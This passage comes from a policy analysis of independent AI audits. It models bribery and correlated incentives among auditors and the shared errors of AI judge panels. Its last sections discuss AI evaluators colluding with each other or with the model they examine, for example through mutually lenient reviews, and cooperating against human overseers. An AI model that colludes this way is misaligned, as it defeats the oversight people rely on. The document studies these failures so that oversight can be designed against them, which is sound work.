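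According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. LawAI objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under these schemes.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl expects the result to be a race to the bottom, with verifiers doing the minimum the government requires and competing on speed and cost. Scholl compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave top marks to bundles of risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another.

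Defenders of licensing reply that the government, not the verifier, would decide how safe a model must be, and that a verifier could lose its licence if the models it approved fell short. They also argue that private specialists understand AI better than officials do, and that competition pushes them to improve their tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed from Fathom's side, compares verification to an independent crash test, though such a test is less reassuring if the carmaker chooses the tester.

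Losing a licence is a serious threat only if the verifier expects it to happen soon. Scholl points out that the credit raters' penalties were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival. If a verifier values a loss at 10% less for each year it is delayed, a $40 million loss ten years from now is equivalent to about $14 million today. With a 25% chance of exposure, the price of silence falls from $10 million to about $3.5 million, and the panel needed under the one-alarm rule grows from 21 auditors to 58. A standard based on outcomes makes such delays likely, because the government may not know that a verifier was too lenient until a model causes harm.

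Random assignment would prevent the race to the bottom, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. I think this overstates the loss. Auditors in Gujarat could not compete for plants, but in the second year they competed for pay based on accuracy. A board could similarly give more assignments to AI auditors whose results held up in back-checks, or who found flaws that others had missed. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the board instead of the developers. However, it would be difficult to measure accuracy well enough to reward it.

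Voluntary schemes also let developers with the most to hide stay out. In Gujarat, the law required eligible plants to submit an audit, but about 30% of the plants submitted none in a typical year, and the new system did not clearly change this. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the plants that submitted no audit under the old system included some particularly dirty ones.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

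LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay when the model causes harm, so it has a financial reason to assess the risk accurately.

The insurer's loss also doesn't depend on anyone proving that it lied, because it has to pay a valid claim whether or not it knew about the problem. In our example, a hidden problem surfaces half the time, but somebody proves the auditor's guilt in only half of those cases. If every problem that surfaces leads to a claim, a $40 million loss gives an insurer a price of silence of $20 million, compared with $10 million for an ordinary auditor. A single insurer that had to cover just over $400 million of harm would be enough to deter collusion in our example.

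Real insurance would probably offer less protection. Policies have limits, and an insurer can't lose more than its capital, so the worst disasters would hardly affect its decision. An insurer might also discover a problem, charge a higher premium and tell nobody, which could be profitable and legal. Requiring insurers to disclose serious findings would help, as would publishing premiums and refusals of cover.

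It is also unclear whether insurers can judge the risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers could price the risk, but they had no good way to verify their customers' security and did little to reduce the risk.

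Insurers might therefore be more useful hiring auditors than doing the audits themselves. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) suggests that insurers or investors could force developers to accept audits. An insurer that chooses the auditor and receives the full report has a reason to want an accurate audit, but if it only asks for a certificate, the developer can still shop for an auditor willing to issue one.

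### Rotation, cooling-off periods and back-checks

A regulator can also limit how close auditors and developers become by requiring rotation, which means an auditor has to give up a developer after a set number of audits. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, which found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. But the evidence on compulsory rotation in accounting is mixed. One study found few benefits from rotating the partner in charge, although companies corrected their accounts more often in the first two years after a change.

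Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a developer, and it requires a larger pool of auditors. If auditors serve for two years and then sit out for four, a panel of three requires nine qualified auditors for one developer. Rotation doesn't help much if the developer picks the replacement. For example, Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from falsifying their readings under the old system.

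For rotation to be informative, the incoming auditor should repeat some of its predecessor's tests on a stored copy of the same model. If a new kind of test finds a flaw, the predecessor may not have thought of that test. If repeating the predecessor's own test reveals a serious flaw that its report left out, that is more suspicious.

A cooling-off period restricts moves between auditors and developers. Former employees of a developer might have to wait two years before auditing it, and auditors might have to wait as long before working there. The wait by itself reduces the value of a promised job only a little. If an auditor values each year's delay at a 10% discount, a job worth $1 million today is worth $810,000 if it starts in two years. The risk that the offer will fall through matters more. If there is an even chance of that each year, the promise is worth only about $200,000. However,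 cooling-off rules also shrink an already small pool of auditors and may discourage good people from joining it.

Regulators can keep a register of where audit staff work after they leave, and compare the reports of those who joined a developer with their colleagues' reports on similar models. One lenient report by an auditor who later joined a developer proves little, but several such cases would justify an investigation, especially if the auditors had softened their drafts shortly before leaving.

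Back-checks repeat part of an audit without warning. The regulator chooses the sample at random after the auditor has committed to its results, and sends a team that doesn't compete with the auditor for the same work. The team needs the same version of the model and the same instructions as the auditor. Otherwise, legitimate differences in their results will look like false reporting.

Honest errors should go in both directions, so results that consistently favour the developer are suspicious. So are results that cluster just inside a limit. Under Gujarat's old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The equivalent in AI would be a series of models that all score just below the level at which a developer has to add safeguards, but whose scores vary much more when somebody else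 runs the tests.

Back-checks can reduce the number of auditors needed. Suppose a back-check always exposes a false report and the regulator checks one report in five. The chance of exposure rises from 25% to 40%, each auditor's price of silence rises from $10 million to $16 million, and the panel needed under the one-alarm rule falls from 21 auditors to 13. If the regulator checked every report, six auditors would be enough. The developer could try to bribe the back-checkers too, so the board should also choose them by lottery and keep their names secret until they have filed their results.

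## Correcting the number for shared incentives

A lottery stops the developer from choosing lenient auditors, and a central fund stops it from rewarding them with fees, but neither makes the auditors independent of one another. In the type model, three auditors were enough when one in five was corruptible, because three independent auditors would all be corruptible only 0.8% of the time. The chance is higher if all three need access to the same developer's models, employ people who might like to work there, and have watched it drop a critic. With these shared incentives, if one auditor is corruptible, the others probably are too.

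### How auditors come to share incentives

Few companies build frontier models, so auditors tend to have the same clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries typically consider an auditor's independence at risk once a single client provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor paid equally by five developers and nobody else would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit for this reason, but that would also let several auditors depend heavily on the same developer.

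Auditors that charge no fees can still share donors. METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, which itself audits developers. If METR and the institute served on the same panel, the British government could pressure both to give a mild verdict. Nothing suggests that it has done so, and METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which removes a more direct conflict. A central fund has the same weakness, because whoever controls it can pressure every auditor at once.

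Auditors can diversify their sources of funding more easily than their sources of access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

Career prospects can also tie auditors to AI developers. METR's Elizabeth Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI developers for staff. If other auditors recruit from the same group of people, their employees may all have the same future employer in mind. Working closely with a developer can also lead to friendships. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who work inside a company, with access similar to an employee's, may soften their findings if they become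 close to its staff.

Finally, auditors may all fear being dropped, and this fear can spread without any communication between them. If a developer drops one auditor after an adverse report, the others learn that the same could happen to them. Fear of a lawsuit could work in the same way. Charnock and colleagues recommend legal protection for evaluators, who may otherwise narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. If all the auditors sign a standard contract without this protection, they all face the same risk.

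Some shared ties make auditors more honest. If two auditors rely on a donor who wants dangers exposed, they will tend to report problems together. The correlation ρ measures how similarly auditors behave, so it can be high even when most of them are honest.

### The effective number

A standard way to correct for correlation is to ask how many independent auditors would give as much information as the actual panel. Suppose n auditors each estimate how dangerous a model is. Each estimate has an error with variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average zero), and the errors of any two auditors have correlation ρ. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of

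(σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. If we set the two equal and solve for m, we get the effective number:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, m is n. When ρ is 1, m is 1, because every auditor makes the same error. Between these extremes, m rises with n but never exceeds 1/ρ, because averaging more estimates cancels only the errors that auditors don't share.

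At a correlation of 0.3, for example, three auditors are worth 1.9 independent ones and nine are worth 2.6. A panel of any size is worth less than 3.4 independent auditors at that correlation, and no more than two at a correlation of 0.5.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for information sources in general, focusing on errors that follow a joint normal distribution. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". The value of adding another source can also fall quickly. Their model deals with mistaken estimates, but an auditor that hides a finding may have estimated the danger accurately.

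### Why the effective number misleads about collusion

The effective number measures the precision of an average, but the one-alarm rule's reliability depends on the chance that all the auditors fail together.

Three independent auditors were enough in the invented example when a reported offer cost $2 million, so we might look for a panel with an effective number of three. This would take 21 auditors at a correlation of 0.3, and no panel would reach it at 0.5. But even at 0.3, the number actually needed could be much smaller than 21, or no number might be enough.

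This is because ρ describes pairs of auditors and doesn't determine how the whole panel behaves. On one panel, different auditors might give in on different occasions, with at least one nearly always holding out. On another, the auditors might usually act separately but occasionally all give in at once. Both panels can have the same ρ, and so the same effective number, but the second is much easier for a developer to exploit. Joint failure can be common among AI models that judge other models' outputs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas less than one such item would be expected in the whole test if their errors were independent.

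To calculate the chance of joint failure, we need an assumption about why auditors fail together. Two simple assumptions give very different answers.

### If the temptation varies from audit to audit

The share of auditors who would collude may depend on the circumstances. It might be one in 20 when auditors are well funded and several developers want their services, and one in two when funding has run out and a single developer has the only model worth studying. Auditors on the same panel face the same circumstances, so their decisions are correlated even if they never speak to each other.

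The beta-binomial model describes this situation. For each audit, it draws the share of corruptible auditors from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average share is p, and a higher ρ makes it vary more between audits. Once the share is fixed, each auditor is an independent draw. The chance that all n auditors are corruptible is then the product of n fractions,

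[p(1 − ρ) + iρ]/[1 − ρ + iρ]

with i running from 0 to n − 1.

Each fraction is the chance that the next auditor is corruptible, given that all the previous ones were. With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.3, the first auditor is corruptible 20% of the time. If it is, the second is corruptible 44% of the time, and if both are, the third is corruptible 57% of the time. Every corruptible auditor is evidence that circumstances are bad, so the chance reaches 82% for the ninth auditor if the first eight are corruptible.

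Multiplying the first three fractions gives a 5.0% chance that all three auditors are corruptible, compared with 0.8% if they were independent. With eight auditors the chance is 1.1%, and it takes nine to bring it below 1%.

The developer gives up when this chance falls below F/(F + G), where F is the cost of a reported offer and G is the developer's gain of $200 million. If F is $2 million, the threshold is just under 1%, so the number of auditors needed rises from three to nine. If F is $20 million, the threshold is 9.1%. Two auditors are both corruptible 8.8% of the time, so two are still barely enough.

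No published study appears to have measured ρ for the incentives of AI auditors, so the value of 0.3 is a guess. The table shows how much the number of auditors needed depends on ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that three auditors are all corruptible | Panel needed if F = $2m | Panel needed if F = $20m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 48 | 3 |

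*All figures are invented, with p at 0.2 and G at $200 million.*

When a reported offer costs $2 million, anywhere from three to 48 auditors could be needed, and the available evidence does little to narrow that range. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.2 among ten AI judges, but that was for honest errors. The correlation among Horten's student officials, a little under 0.6, would require more than 100 auditors with F at $2 million, but that experiment is too weak to base policy on.

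At a correlation of 0.3, three auditors would be enough again if a reported offer cost the developer about $11 million. At $20 million, the correlation hardly matters. A regulator that can't measure ρ may therefore do better to increase F than to add auditors. Increasing F works only against offers that somebody can report, not against hints.

In the price model, auditors' prices can also fall together, because all the auditors may rely on the same investigators to expose collusion. Suppose budget cuts reduce the chance of exposure from 25% to 5%. Without rewards, each auditor's price falls from $10 million to $2 million, and the panel needed under the one-alarm rule grows from 21 auditors to 101. With a $30 million reward for an adverse report, the price falls only from $40 million to $32 million, and the panel grows from six to seven. Rewards therefore limit the effect of weaker enforcement,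 provided that auditors still expect to receive them.

### If one event compromises everyone

In the beta-binomial model, a large enough panel always works. This is no longer true if a single event can compromise every auditor at once.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) analyses this possibility for AI agents that audit other AI agents. An auditing agent may share a model, tools or a host with the agent it examines, and a defect in any of these could make both miss the same fault. The paper adapts the beta-factor model, which engineers use to estimate how often one event disables all the backups in a safety system. In the adapted version, each shared component has some chance of making every agent miss the fault. If none does, each agent has a separate chance of missing it.

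Ghanem and Al-Bander treat incentives separately, but the same calculation works for them. If an event that compromises everyone has probability γ, and auditors are otherwise corruptible independently with probability p, the chance that all n are corruptible is

γ + (1 − γ)pⁿ

Suppose there is a 5% chance (γ) that a shared incentive makes every auditor corruptible, and otherwise a 20% chance (p) that each auditor is corruptible independently. The chance that all the auditors are corruptible is then 24% with one auditor, 8.8% with two, 5.8% with three and 5.03% with five. Adding auditors doesn't reduce the shared risk, so no panel can bring the total below 5%. If a reported offer costs the developer $2 million, no number of auditors is enough to deter collusion. That cost would have to exceed about $10.5 million for any number to be enough.

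An auditor outside the common cause helps much more than another insider. Suppose the event can't affect this auditor, which has an independent 20% chance of being corruptible. One insider and one outsider then fail 4.8% of the time (24% of 20%), less often than any number of insiders alone. Adding a second outsider with no connection to the first lowers the failure rate to 0.96%, just below the threshold for F = $2 million, so these three auditors are enough. Five insiders and one outsider are not enough, because they fail 1.01% of the time.

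Common causes also add up. If there is a 3% chance that the developer threatens everyone's access and a 2% chance that a shared funder applies pressure, the chance of at least one is 4.9%. Guaranteeing access would lower this to 2%, which adding more insiders could not do. Ghanem and Al-Bander combine shared components in the same way. They acknowledge that this overstates the risk when two components fail through the same mechanism. Some incentives do overlap like this, since a developer that threatens an auditor's access is probably also threatening its future contracts.

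The limit is hard to estimate because data on pairs of auditors provide little information about it. The next table compares the two models with p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3 in both. In the common-cause model, these values correspond to a 7.0% chance of an event that compromises every auditor, plus a separate 14% chance for each auditor of being compromised individually.

| Auditors | All corruptible if independent | Beta-binomial | Common cause |
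|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| 9 | Under 0.001% | 0.9% | 7.0% |

*All figures are invented.*

The two models give identical results for one or two auditors. But if a reported offer costs $2 million, nine auditors are enough under the beta-binomial model, while no number is enough under the common-cause model. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a similar result for missed faults and credit it to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of about 0.44, nine reviewers all miss a fault 0.9% of the time under the beta-binomial model and 4.6% under the common-cause model. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat the limit from the common-cause model as an upper bound. They also note that telling the models apart would take panels of at least three, and that their own parameters are assumptions, not measurements.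 Such data on auditors' incentives would be even harder to collect, because successful collusion is usually secret.

Auditors with no shared ties can also fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists attributed such failures to inputs that are hard for every program. Similarly, some audits may tempt every auditor to collude. For example, if a false clean report is worth $2 billion to the developer instead of $200 million, the developer can afford to offer every auditor a larger bribe. So it would be a mistake to set ρ to zero just because nobody has found a shared tie.

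More seriously, both models treat bad circumstances as a matter of luck, when a developer can sometimes create them. If it can tell every auditor that access depends on good relations, it doesn't have to wait for the 5% of cases in which that pressure would arise on its own.

A developer that can't cause the event may still notice when it happens and make offers only then, just as it could wait for a favorable lottery draw. The public then faces a 5% risk in each audit. If the event struck each audit independently, it would have an 87% chance of happening at least once in 40 audits.

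### Estimating dependence

Since nobody knows ρ, it is easier to start from ties that somebody can check. Engineers who use the beta-factor model have a similar problem and estimate the share of common failures with a structured checklist. A regulator could do the same for a panel of auditors in three steps.

1. **List the shared ties.** For each auditor, record its main clients and funders, who grants its access, where its staff used to work and might work next, what shares they hold, and who could drop it or sue it. A tie matters if someone could use it to influence an audit and if it is large enough to affect the auditor's decision. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may own part of an AI developer through an index fund, for instance, but a small holding of this kind is unlikely to sway anyone.
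2. **Group the auditors by these ties.** Put two auditors in the same group if one decision or event could compromise both. If the first shares a funder with the second, and the second shares a gatekeeper with the third, the cautious choice is to put all three in one group.
3. **Count the groups.** Compare this count, instead of the number of auditors, with the number needed under independence.

Suppose a panel has nine auditors. Five are non-profits that depend on the developer's voluntary access. Two are consultancies that sell the developer other services. One is a government institute that has a legal right of access but funds two of the non-profits. The last is a security firm that an insurer hires and pays, with access guaranteed by the insurance contract. These nine auditors count as three: the non-profits and the institute together, the two consultancies together, and the security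 firm on its own.

Three groups would be just enough in the running example if they were fully independent, but they probably aren't. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the error correlation was 0.53 between AI judges from the same model family and still 0.34 between judges from different families. If a correlation of even 0.1 remained between groups of auditors, the regulator would need four groups when a reported offer costs $2 million.

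To estimate what correlation remains, the regulator could ask people who know the auditors a simple question: if you learned that one group had colluded, how likely would you think it that another would? If p is 20% and the answer is c, then

ρ = (c − p)/(1 − p)

An answer of 28% implies a correlation of 0.1, 44% implies 0.3 and 60% implies 0.5. The regulator could also ask for the correlation directly. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found in *Assessing dependence* that people's direct estimates varied less than estimates derived from other questions. Averaging one person's estimates from several methods could improve accuracy. But these estimates would still be opinions, and experts who know the auditors well may be reluctant to think badly of them.

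The list of ties also shows which ones are worth breaking. If a law guaranteed access for all nine auditors, the three non-profits that the institute doesn't fund would no longer belong to its group. Unless they shared some other tie, such as a common career path, each would count separately. The panel would then have six groups instead of three without adding any auditors.

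## When auditors rely on AI models

Auditors with different funders, clients and career prospects can still depend on the same software. Testing an AI model can produce far more text than a small team can read, so an auditor may have another AI model read it and flag anything worrying. If six otherwise independent auditors use the same model for this, they will all tend to miss whatever it misses.

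Suppose each of the six auditors would independently miss a given flaw 20% of the time. All six would then miss it about once in 16,000 audits. If there is also a 10% chance that their shared AI model fails to flag the flaw and all six miss it as a result, the rate rises to about one in ten audits. In those audits, the developer gets a clean report without bribing anyone.

A corrupt auditor who relies on AI can also blame the model. If this halved the chance of proving guilt, the bribe needed to keep each auditor silent in the invented example would fall from $10 million to $5 million. Under the one-alarm rule, the panel would then have to grow from 21 auditors to 41.

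AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models, might also seem a cheap way to enlarge the panel. Running nine of them costs very little compared with a $600,000 audit. Verga and colleagues proposed such panels in 2024 and, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that panels of smaller, diverse models did better than single large judges on six datasets. A panel's value depends on how often its members make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure for AI judges much more easily than they can measure the incentives of human auditors.

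### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the most common human answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones under the effective-number formula, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6.

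The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, though they didn't always choose the same wrong answer. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of these, an error rate of 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

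The ambiguity of some sentence pairs explains little of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. People also made shared errors, but fewer of them. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, assuming the people who gave them were interchangeable.

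*Agreement Overstates Evidence* used a task closer to auditing, in which judges picked the better of two responses to a prompt. Five small open models, each given two styles of instructions, made up the ten judges. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. On a second dataset, errors were more similar within a model family than across families, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

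The same paper tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three more capable models from different companies. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent judges. Such a panel can still be the better choice because its members make fewer mistakes. But even though the models came from different companies, they were less likely to catch one another's mistakes than equally accurate independent judges would be.

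Asking the same model several times helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models. Each model judged ten times whether each response agreed with a reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under the paper's statistical model, even an unlimited number of ratings would be worth no more than 3.13 independent ones in any setting tested.

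| Panel | Votes | Worth in independent votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 2.18 | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* |
| Five small open models, two sets of instructions each | 10 | 3.51 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| Three frontier models from three companies | 3 | 1.41 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| One model asked ten times | 10 | 1.07 to 1.81 | Zhang and Martinez |

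The tasks differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. None of the tasks involved searching a long transcript for signs of danger, and judges might share more or fewer errors when doing that.

A higher effective number doesn't always mean a more reliable panel, either. In one test, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* left the judges' votes unchanged but reversed up to 20% of the answer key. It reversed the answers for pairs of responses where judges biased by the order of the responses had already supported the one that now counted as wrong. With more reversals, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But accuracy fell to 79% even among the decisions with the strongest majorities. The errors came from a subgroup of judges, and averaging over all pairs of judges concealed this.

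### Why models from different companies fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even when the models shared neither.

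Auditors may not know about some ties between models. A model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Two auditors who had chosen these models for diversity would have gained almost no benefit from using different ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar trend among 130 models. The study compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models still made more similar mistakes. If this trend has continued, auditors who all choose the best available model will share more errors over time, even if they buy from different companies.

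AI judges also tend to be lenient towards models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without giving the judges the correct solutions. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% accurate and a Llama model 67% accurate, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after controlling for accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, but Kim and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark that mistake as correct.

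This matters most when an auditor uses one of a developer's models to help examine another. The auditor might do this because the developer offers free access or because its models are the best available. At least one auditor on the panel should use a model from a different developer and have people read a random sample of the material that no AI model has filtered.

Auditors that rely on different kinds of AI systems may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between ordinary language models and a separate class of judges called decision models. However, it tested only two decision models, which the paper describes as too few to generalize from.

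### An older result from software engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, several are very unlikely to fail at once.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using the 27 programs mentioned earlier. Students at two American universities wrote the programs to decide whether radar signals came from an incoming missile, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. The researchers ran every program on a million random test cases.

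Six of the programs never failed, and the others each passed more than 99% of the tests. But on some tests, eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed 1% of the time, eight would have failed together only about once in five billion tests if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

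Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a later partial replication by Hatton, who used a different problem and also found that failures were not independent. Hatton also showed that using several versions could still improve reliability usefully without independence. The same is probably true of AI judges. A nine-judge panel worth two independent judges may catch errors that a single judge would miss, but it shouldn't be counted as nine independent judges.

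### What shared errors say about collusion

Nobody offered the AI judges anything for a favourable verdict, so these experiments measure shared mistakes, not corruption. It would be wrong to use the 0.39 from the nine-judge study as ρ in the earlier calculations for corruptible auditors. Two auditors who use the same AI model can miss the same flaws even though only one would sell its report, and two who use completely different tools can both give in to the same threat.

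The two risks can combine, as in the common-cause model. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 20% chance of being corruptible, and a shared AI model causes all of them to miss a given flaw 5% of the time. The public could get a false or mistaken clean result in about 5.8% of the audits where the flaw exists. Adding auditors who use the same AI model would barely reduce this rate, but removing the shared failure would reduce it to 0.8%.

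Adding AI judges also protects less against bribery than adding separate auditors. Although a developer can't pay an AI judge, it can pay the organization that runs it, which chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides what to publish. Nine AI judges run by one auditor therefore count as one auditor. In our example, silencing six separate auditors costs the developer $240 million, while silencing one auditor costs $40 million, however many AI judges it runs. An AI judge helps more if the regulator runs it on its own copy of the test results, because the developer would then have to win over somebody at the regulator as well.

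Letting a single AI judge block a release would be risky. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on only 290 of the 1,000 items, so at least one was wrong on 71%. Not all of these errors were equivalent to false alarms, but a panel of similar judges might raise so many false alarms that hardly any safe model would pass. It seems better to have a person review the material when an AI judge raises an alarm, then decide whether to raise a formal one.

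A regulator can measure shared errors directly by planting known flaws in the material that auditors examine and counting how many all of them miss. This avoids inferring joint failure from pairs of auditors, which was the weak point of the earlier models. If at least one auditor caught each of 300 planted flaws, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the whole panel would miss fewer than 1% of flaws of that kind. But real flaws may be harder to find, and the test doesn't measure whether an auditor would report a flaw it was being paid to ignore.

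### Whether AI evaluators could collude deliberately

AI evaluators might also cooperate with one another, or with the model they are examining, without being asked or paid to. For example, two AI agents that repeatedly review each other's work might learn that lenient reviews earn both of them higher scores. Unlike collusion with the developer, this could harm the developer too.

Some AI safety researchers expect highly capable AI systems to cooperate against the people overseeing them, in which case having one system check another would achieve little. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2022 essay, *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*, that such collusion is possible but not inevitable. In his view, collusion becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and diverse, and people can decide how many systems to use and how different to make them.

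Drexler's argument resembles the one-alarm rule and is equally vulnerable to a common cause. If ten evaluators each independently have a 50% chance of going along with a plot, all ten will do so about once in a thousand cases. But adding evaluators doesn't help if something they share makes them all go along. The argument therefore depends much more on the evaluators' diversity than on their number.

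Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to schemes of this kind earlier in 2022, in *AGI Ruin*. He expected sufficiently intelligent systems to coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and so to behave like a single agent even when people set them against one another. If he is right, extra evaluators add nothing once they are capable enough. But his scenario requires the systems to know a lot about one another and to have goals that coordination would serve. Overseers can influence both, although it is unclear how much they could do so with systems much more capable than people.

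The measurements above support a less speculative objection to Drexler's argument, which needs evaluators that differ in relevant ways. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and if they also make similar choices, they might settle on the same policy without communicating. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that agents built from the same underlying model are more likely to converge in this way. However, similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions are only weak evidence of similar goals.

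Collusion may not require a plan. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned through trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs never communicated, and nobody had designed them to collude. In such a case, a more honest program would have no secret agreement to expose. However, Keppo and colleagues found in 2025 that using more language-model agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion. This supports Drexler's claim, but it doesn't establish how many AI evaluators would be enough.

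### Applying human anti-collusion measures to AI

Idowu and colleagues sort measures against human collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They propose an equivalent of each for AI systems. The paper is mostly conceptual, so its proposals are best read as ideas to test.

Sanctions could mean penalizing a system during training, removing some of its tools or excluding it from future work. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, collusion between pricing programs fell sharply as the penalty for high prices increased, and almost disappeared at the highest penalties. Penalties are less useful after deployment, because a developer can copy or slightly change a model and reintroduce it under another name. An AI evaluator's L, as defined earlier, may therefore be close to zero, so the organization that runs it should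 bear the loss.

Leniency gives immunity or a reward to the first system that reports a plot, much like the Traitor's contract. In 2023, Banerjee proposed a version for pricing programs. If one program abandons a high price and the others punish it by cutting theirs, the platform compensates that program for its lost revenue. In theory, this guarantee breaks up the collusion without the platform having to pay. But agents might make false accusations, or take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect the rewards. And if they fell into collusion through trial and error, they may have no information about it to report.

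Market design changes the conditions under which AI systems interact. For AI evaluators, this could mean giving each one only the information it needs, limiting communication between them and collecting every verdict before revealing any. An operator could also use models from different developers and regularly change which ones work together. These measures have drawbacks, since two evaluators that can't communicate can't combine two small clues into one serious finding.

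Governance separates the people who run the evaluators from those who check them. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team responsible for an agent's performance not set the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also suggest rotating the overseeing models and giving people the power to suspend a system when monitoring raises a serious alarm. Applied to an audit, these measures would prevent both the developer and the auditor from quietly replacing an AI evaluator that kept finding problems.

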